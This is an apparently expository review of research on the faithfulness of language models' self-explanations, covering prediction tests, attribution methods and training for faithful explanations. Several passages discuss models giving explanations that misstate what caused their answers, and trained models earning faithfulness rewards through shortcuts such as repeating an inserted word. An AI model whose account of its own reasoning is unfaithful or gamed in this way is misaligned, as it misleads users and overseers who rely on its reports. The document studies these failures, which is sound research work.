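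Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three optimised tools help an observer predict a model, but they compared the tools with having no tool, not with a self-explanation. The tools are trained to turn a network's internal values into descriptions or lists of features. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

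Karvonen and colleagues found that none of the tools improved the observer's predictions for either of two target models. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. These tools are optimised to describe internal values rather than to predict behaviour, so an explainer fitted to the target model's answers might still improve the observer's predictions.

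Even if self-explanations beat every outsider's explanations, introspection would be only one possible reason. In a summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes another possibility, *self-simulation*, for models that predict their own behaviour. A model can work out what it would answer and report that, without any insight into why it would give that answer.

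Other evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the others were more capable. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work on judgements about language in which similarity between models largely accounted for the apparent advantage of self-reports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted their own temperature setting no better than they predicted other models'.

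*Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses a proposal by Song and colleagues that a self-report should count as privileged only if it is more reliable than any outside method that uses the same amount of computation or less. A self-explanation takes very little computation, so an explainer that needed 200 queries could predict the model better without disproving privileged access under this definition. A user who only wanted accurate predictions would still prefer the explainer.

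### A key sentence against a self-explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations directly with an attribution method. The study used three target models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-mini was the observer. The test set had 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same encyclopedia passage. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the target model should reply "NA" to these.

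The attribution method was MExGen, designed for models that generate text. It alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the probability of the model's answer. It scores whole sentences first, then the words within the highest-scoring sentence. MExGen calculated these scores with a variant of SHAP. A template turns the result into prose, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence. Picking the top sentence is a simple form of optimisation, but it optimises for influence on the original answer, not for success on the prediction test.

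The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Self-explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Key sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Key sentence and key word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Key word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
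| Attributions reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The key sentence helped the observer more than the self-explanation given after the answer for every model, and the chain of thought helped more than both. Rewording the attributions made them read more smoothly but removed most of their value to the observer. Length can't explain this, since the reworded explanations and the chains of thought both averaged about 31 words for Llama. The rewording may have kept the part of the sentence that supported the original answer and dropped details useful for the new question.

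The choice of sentence also mattered. For Llama, the sentence that MExGen ranked highest added 16.9 points, while a randomly chosen one added 4.5.

How much the key sentence leads depends on the observer. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer instead of GPT-5-mini, the key sentence added 3.9 points for Llama, compared with 1.6 for the self-explanation given after the answer. The chain of thought still added 17.9 points.

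Other studies didn't find the same advantage for chains of thought. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning before the answer and explaining afterwards. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for the user gave larger gains than the raw reasoning. The raw reasoning averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, so the relevant reasons may have been harder to find there. The chains of thought in Hong and Roth's experiment were only a sentence or two long.

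### What the observer learned about the passage

The printed prompts included both questions and the target model's first answer but not the passage, so an explanation could help GPT-5-mini by revealing what the passage contained.

One new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the target model would answer 1890. It changed its prediction to "NA", the target model's answer, after reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. But anyone who had read the passage could have supplied that fact.

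Hong and Roth measured how much of the benefit was specific to the model by using one model's chain of thought to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 for predicting those of the other two models. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

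The comparison between 24.0 and 18.2 mixes different target models, and Mistral's answers were harder to predict whichever model supplied the reasoning. It is fairer to keep the target model fixed and read down each column:

| Author of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

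Each model's own reasoning was the most useful for predicting it, though sometimes by a small margin. In the last column, Qwen's reasoning leads Mistral's by about five questions out of 1,204. On a looser measure that gives credit for partly matching answers, Mistral's reasoning was slightly more useful for predicting Qwen than Qwen's own. On average, another model's reasoning gave about nine-tenths of the benefit of the model's own, close to the proportion in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues.

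Hong and Roth also ran a test in which the observer did have the passage. They trained a small student model to imitate each target model's answers, with or without the explanations as extra training material, then tested it on new questions without explanations. Training on the key sentences made almost no difference, and for Llama it lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Training on chains of thought raised accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Learning from explanations is a different task from reading them, but the result suggests that much of the key sentence's original benefit came from showing the observer part of a passage it couldn't see.

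### Better predictions from a false explanation

A capable observer can often predict a capable model by answering the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a classification task and asked them to predict another classifier's labels. The researchers balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time, and always giving the correct label would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, the observers scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because they found the same texts confusing. Adding explanations made only a small difference.

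Replacing the labels with names such as "Class 1" stops the observer from doing this but favours explanations that reveal what the names stand for. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, an explanation consisting only of the word "surgeon" beat every genuine explanation of the same type. Hase and colleagues had tried to control for this problem of explanations giving away the answer. Poché and colleagues recommend using this empty explanation as a baseline and including more of the classifier's errors in the test.

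This shortcut works less well on the records that Mayne and colleagues used. Their target models averaged between 39% and 68% correct on the six datasets with known answers, so an observer who assumed the models would answer correctly would often have mispredicted them.

A false explanation can still improve predictions on such records if it names something that tends to vary with the real cause. Suppose that a target model judges whether employees will leave using only their length of service, and that any difference in length of service changes its answer, but its explanations cite salary. Among 100 pairs of employees, both salary and length of service differ in 60, only length of service differs in 20, and only salary differs in 20.

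An observer who believes the explanation predicts a change whenever the salaries differ, and is right about the 60 pairs and wrong about the other 40. If the observer would have got 50 right by guessing, the normalised gain is (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 20%. Three of the 18 real models scored below 20%.

Changing one feature at a time, as Matton and colleagues did, would immediately expose the flaw in this explanation. But Mayne and colleagues found that such edits can produce people unlike anyone in the data, such as an executive earning less than $3,000 a month. A model's answer about that executive may be little help in predicting how it treats ordinary employees.

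A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions. A network's weights describe its computation completely, as Chen and colleagues point out, but no human observer could use them to predict an answer. Even a true explanation that a choice was arbitrary would not help an observer predict the model, because arbitrary choices can't be predicted. GPT-5.2 gave this explanation in one driving dilemma where five people would die either way. Checking whether its choice was arbitrary would require asking it the same question many times.

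## Can models be trained or guided to explain themselves more faithfully?

FaithLM searches for a better explanation of each answer and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can also train a model to write more faithful explanations at the first attempt. Training examples are hard to find because nobody has a collection of answers labelled with their true causes. The training studies of 2025 and 2026 therefore run experiments on the model and train it on the results.

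After a model is trained to explain itself more faithfully, its explanations may score higher because they describe its behaviour better, because its behaviour has changed, or because it has learned a pattern in the test that has little to do with what causes its behaviour. To tell these apart, researchers need a test that was not used in training.

### Rewarding a model for citing what changed its answer

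Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Like Wang and Atanasova, they inserted text into a question and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. They also penalised the model for citing an insertion that made no difference, so that it would not benefit from mentioning every word.

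An insertion's *influence* is whether it changed the answer, and its *mention* is whether the explanation cites it. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" may change the model's answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. The reward is 1 if influence and mention agree and 0 if they don't.

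*Phi-CCT*, a measure from earlier work by Siegel and colleagues, is the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. Here is an invented set of 100 insertions:

| | Explanation cites the insertion | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 40 | 10 |
| Answer unchanged | 15 | 35 |

If the cells are $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the correlation is

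$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{40 \times 35 - 10 \times 15}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 55 \times 45}} \approx 0.50$$

A model that cited insertions equally often whether or not they changed its answer would score 0. Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. With that balance, a model that scores $\phi$ correctly cites an insertion that changed its answer, or correctly omits one that didn't, in at most $(1+\phi)/2$ of cases. A score of 0.50 therefore means the model does so in at most about 75% of cases.

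They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and Social IQA. Some insertions were random words that fitted the grammar, such as "tutorially". Others were opinions in favour of a wrong option, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". For each prompt, the model wrote 16 explanations of an answer it had already given, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. The unseen tasks were ComVE and StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that need several steps of reasoning. These are the Phi-CCT scores when a model faced the type of insertion it had trained on:

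| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Unseen tasks, before | Unseen tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains on new questions from familiar tasks are large. Transfer to unseen tasks is consistent only for opinions, although Cheah and colleagues describe it as consistent in general. With random words, both models' scores on unseen tasks had a margin of error of about 0.07, so neither model's gain is clear.

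They also found a hint of transfer between the two types of insertion. They write that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, which they consider surprising because a model that had only memorised a habit of citing odd adverbs would have no reason to cite a teacher. However, their results table gives only 0.057 for that direction, and 0.178 for training on opinions and testing on random words. If the table is right, there is still some transfer, since Llama scored 0.048 on random words before training. Qwen showed no such gain.

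### Earning the reward without knowing the cause

A model trained on opinions could learn a shortcut, which is to cite the teacher only when its own answer matches the teacher's suggestion. It can see both when it writes the explanation, so it needs no information about what happened inside it. If the teacher suggested C and the model answered C, the opinion probably changed the answer, whereas if the model answered A, the opinion probably didn't. Random words can't be compared with the answer in this way, which may be why training on them achieved less on unseen tasks.

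Researchers could detect the shortcut by looking only at cases where the answer matches the suggested option. The model would have chosen that option anyway in some of them. If, within these cases, it cites the opinion more often when the opinion changed its answer, it has learned something beyond the rule. An explanation produced by the rule could still be useful, because a user would learn that the teacher's opinion may have swayed the answer.

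The check for mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, and the paper's examples show that it can err in both directions. One question asks what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Llama answered that Remy would give directions in an organised fashion. When "tutorially" was inserted before "organized", it switched to making sure that the directions were accurate. After training on random words, it explained that Remy would be concise "without worrying about making sure they are accurate", or organised in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains "tutorially", even though it contradicts the answer and doesn't mention that the word made a difference.

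In the other example, Qwen's answer changed from "yes" to "maybe" when "a model is doing a shoot" became "a model is smilingly doing a shoot". The untrained Qwen explained that the new sentence introduced the idea of smiling, which the original text didn't confirm. This describes the change well, but the check didn't count it as mentioning the added word and gave no reward. If such misses are common, part of the measured gain may come from models learning to repeat added words exactly, such as writing "smilingly" instead of "smiling".

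Training may also have changed the models' answers. Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels from the untrained model and did not update them, so an insertion labelled as influential may no longer have influenced the trained model. They acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. They measured neither this drift nor accuracy on the tasks, so it is unknown whether training made the models less accurate. They found that trained models wrote shorter explanations and, when they correctly cited an insertion, copied no more of the prompt than before.

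An experiment by Cheah and colleagues suggests that detecting a cause and reporting it are different skills. They used supervised training to teach models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. When the insertions were random words in familiar tasks, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But when the trained models wrote explanations, they still tended to leave out the influential word or say it had no effect.

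### Training on words found by deletion

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) creates its training explanations with occlusion, an attribution method that scores each word by replacing it with a redaction marker. The highest-scoring word serves as a proxy for the true explanation.

The model learns three styles of explanation based on this word. For the negative text "I hate waking up early", it learns to name "hate", to redact "hate" from the sentence, or to write "I love waking up early" as an edit that would change the answer. The model itself supplies "love" when asked for a word that fits the other label. An explanation passes the test if removing or changing the word as indicated changes the model's answer in a new session.

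Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu-2, a chat model built on Llama 2, on 50,000 of these explanations. They mixed in 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training so that the models would keep their other skills. These are the shares of explanations by the larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that passed before and after training:

| Style | Sentiment of tweets | Whether one sentence follows from another | Topic of news |
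|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redact the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Edit the text | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both model sizes, 15 of the 18 rates rose. Training on the correct answers without explanations produced little improvement and often a decline, so practice at the tasks doesn't account for the gains.

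On sentiment, the pass rates for naming a word are low but close to the highest possible. With only two labels, if removing the most influential word doesn't change the answer, removing any other single word won't either. The stand-ins' pass rate is therefore roughly the maximum for explanations that name one word. On a sample of training texts, it was 30.4% for the larger model and 34.2% for the smaller one. After training, the two models reached 25.5% and 30.0% on new texts, so they had learned most of what they could from the stand-ins.

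That ceiling also means that about two-thirds of the stand-ins fail the test themselves. In the invented review "Slow, funny, charming", two words jointly decide the answer, but the stand-in would name only "charming". If the model answered "desk" because of its place in the list, deletion would still pick out some word from the text, and the model would learn to give that word as its reason. The edited texts have another weakness, since a model asked for a word that fits the other label can rely on common sense about which words are positive or negative.

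Training models to name words partly carried over to other tasks. After training on sentiment, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7.2 points on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and by 4.4 points on news topics. The other two styles did not transfer reliably to unseen tasks. Training transferred more between styles than between tasks, and models trained only to name words also became better at redacting and editing texts.

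Doi and colleagues checked whether the model had just memorised a vocabulary. A model trained on sentiment often named words such as "hate" and "love" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. This rules out a fixed list of emotional words, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a person guessing which words decide a news topic would choose similar ones. The tests for all three styles also rely on changing a word and checking whether the answer changes. Doi and colleagues left open whether the trained explanations would help anyone predict the model's behaviour.

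They report no significant loss of accuracy, but in their results for news topics, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one after training to name words. On sentiment, accuracy rose by 7 or 8 points. These changes also matter for faithfulness, because a less certain classifier may change its answer whenever a word is removed, which would raise the pass rate even if the explanations were no better. Researchers could measure this effect by removing the words that the *untrained* model named and checking whether the trained model changes its answer.

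### Does a gain on one test carry over to others?

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on one test of faithfulness and evaluated them on others. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and a program scores them on the chosen test. The model then learns to imitate the highest-scoring chain. In a second version, training also makes the lowest-scoring chain less likely. The experiments covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

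Zaman and Srivastava's grading included five of the tests: early answering, filler tokens, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and CC-SHAP, which was too slow to use for training. The sixth test changes the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge in one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. For example, if the reasoning relies on the claim that rest is good for health, removing that knowledge should affect the answer.

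Training on one of the four tests that alter the chain of thought improved the score on another of the four in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If rises and falls were equally likely, we would expect 36 on each dataset. Training on the unlearning test improved the other scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, where Sun and colleagues excluded one set-up. They therefore recommend the unlearning test as the better training target.

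The gains were small, though, averaging 0.013 across all the tests for imitation and 0.020 for the version with both good and bad examples, on scales that run up to 1. Some tests also conflict. Training on the adding-mistakes test worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because models score better on paraphrasing when their answers stay the same and better on adding mistakes when their answers change.

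Sun and colleagues achieved much larger gains by combining models. When they added together the weight changes from training Llama on early answering and on filler tokens, its scores on those two tests rose from 0.12 and 0.15 to 0.38 each, but its paraphrasing score moved further from the ideal of zero. The combined model may simply depend more on the text before its answer, so that both damaging that text and harmlessly rewording it would affect the model more.

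Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 8 points on OpenBookQA and barely changed on LogiQA, whereas it fell in Doi and colleagues' experiments. One example suggests that training may make explanations more consistent with answers. Before training, Qwen chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, but wrote that the benefits of a spa might not amount to better health. After training, it cited the fact, supplied with the question, that rest is good for health. Sun and colleagues found that most gains shared by several tests came from this kind of consistency. Such consistency is welcome, but it doesn't show that the stated reason caused the answer.

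Agreement among tests is also limited evidence when the tests are weak. Sun and colleagues say they measure how far the tests agree and don't claim the tests are valid. The edited models that Zaman and Srivastava used to grade tests could provide a stricter check. After training a model to explain itself, researchers could edit it to treat Berlin as the capital of France, then ask why it denies that Paris is the capital. A model that had learned to report causes should cite Berlin, even though its training on explanations never mentioned capitals.

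### Training models to predict experiments on themselves

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* keeps the target model fixed and trains a copy of it to predict the results of experiments on the original. The copy therefore explains the model as it was before this training, and the original's behaviour can't change to suit the explanations.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* covers three kinds of question. For the first, the researchers add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer predicts whether and how the target's answer would change without it. For the second, they copy internal values from the target's run on "Rome is the capital of" into its run on "Paris is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the output changes from "France". For the third, the explainer describes the kind of text that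 activates a given *feature*, a direction in the target's internal space that often corresponds to a concept such as city names.

These are the shares of predictions about Qwen3 8B that were exactly right:

| Explainer | Copying internal values | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half. Training therefore matters far more than the choice of explainer.

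Cheah and colleagues' experiment lacks a control like the comparison with Llama. Llama was trained on the same results as Qwen, so it could learn the same patterns in the test, such as which questions make hints effective. Qwen's 25-point lead on hints therefore comes from something Llama couldn't learn from the training data. That may be only self-simulation, since a copy of Qwen can work out its own answer to the question without the hint.

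Explainers describe a target model's features better when their internal values resemble the target's, and close relatives of the target do about as well as a trained copy of it. A language model judged how well each explainer's descriptions matched the reference labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 100. The trained copy scored 76.2, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 74.1, even with extra training to align its internal values with the target's.

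This resemblance also reduces the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures. Qwen reached only 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than the copy's. Researchers could therefore label a small share of a model's features and train the model to describe the rest.

The reference labels contained errors, as Doi and colleagues' stand-ins did. The trained copy's descriptions still scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3) on a test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active. A model can average out random errors in its training data, but not errors that all point the same way, such as labels that always name a single word as the cause.

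A prediction that "the answer would change to B" is much narrower than the explanation most users want. Training was also separate for each type of question, so the results don't show that training a model to predict the effect of hints would make it better at explaining its answers in prose.

### Guidance without training, and a test from inside the model

Attributions can also guide an explanation while a model writes it. Wang and Atanasova gave the model a list of important words between drafts. Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that uses integrated gradients to find information in the question that a chain of thought has left out, and then restores it. When the method combines answers from several chains of thought by voting, it gives more weight to chains that contain more of the information.

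Other methods guide the structure of the reasoning. Cheah and colleagues describe one that splits a question into sub-questions, and another, FLARE, that has the model turn a problem into a logic program and simulate running it. Comparing the simulation with a real run of the program can reveal reasoning errors. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the model doesn't learn to explain itself better, but the answers it gives without them can't get worse.

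A test that only checks for the important words can't fairly evaluate a method that supplies them. Activation patching instead provides evidence from inside the model.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* compares three runs of the model. The first uses the normal question. The second uses a version with a few words swapped so that the answer should change. The third uses the swapped version but restores one internal state, at word position $i$ and layer $l$, from the normal run. The effect of that state is

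$$C_{i,l} = p(\hat{y} \mid \text{swapped, state } (i,l) \text{ restored}) - p(\hat{y} \mid \text{swapped})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's original output. A large value means that restoring the state brings much of the original output back. Repeating this for all relevant positions and layers gives one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. Causal Faithfulness is the cosine similarity of the two grids. If three states have effects of 0.6, 0.1 and 0 on the answer and 0.3, 0.05 and 0 on the explanation, the similarity is 1, because the proportions match. If their effects on the explanation are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, it is only about 0.03.

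An earlier version of the technique added random noise instead of swapping words. On ComVE, noise left the model almost undecided between the two answers, while swapping words reversed its preference. The study also found that patching gave the swapped words more weight than the rest of the text in nearly 95% of cases. SHAP, which CC-SHAP depends on, did so in only 12% of cases with the swapped version.

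The test covered six Gemma 2 models, a base model and a chat model at each of three sizes. The chat model scored higher than the base model in all nine comparisons across three datasets. On ComVE, for example, the middle-sized chat model scored 0.40 and its base model scored 0.24. On the CC-SHAP measure, the chat model scored higher in only five of the nine comparisons. Chat training may therefore improve faithfulness without targeting it. However, the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the chat models' prompts included none, which could account for some of the difference.

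Causal Faithfulness compares the internal states behind a model's answer with those behind its explanation, and doesn't measure what the explanation says. The answer "desk" and the explanation that desks have drawers may draw on the same states just because both are about desks. The explanation could then score well even if the model chose "desk" for its place in the list. The measure would be more useful as a second test after training like Cheah and colleagues'. If Phi-CCT and Causal Faithfulness both rose, it would be hard to attribute the gains to repeating the inserted word, since repetition alone doesn't make the explanation depend on the states that produced the answer.
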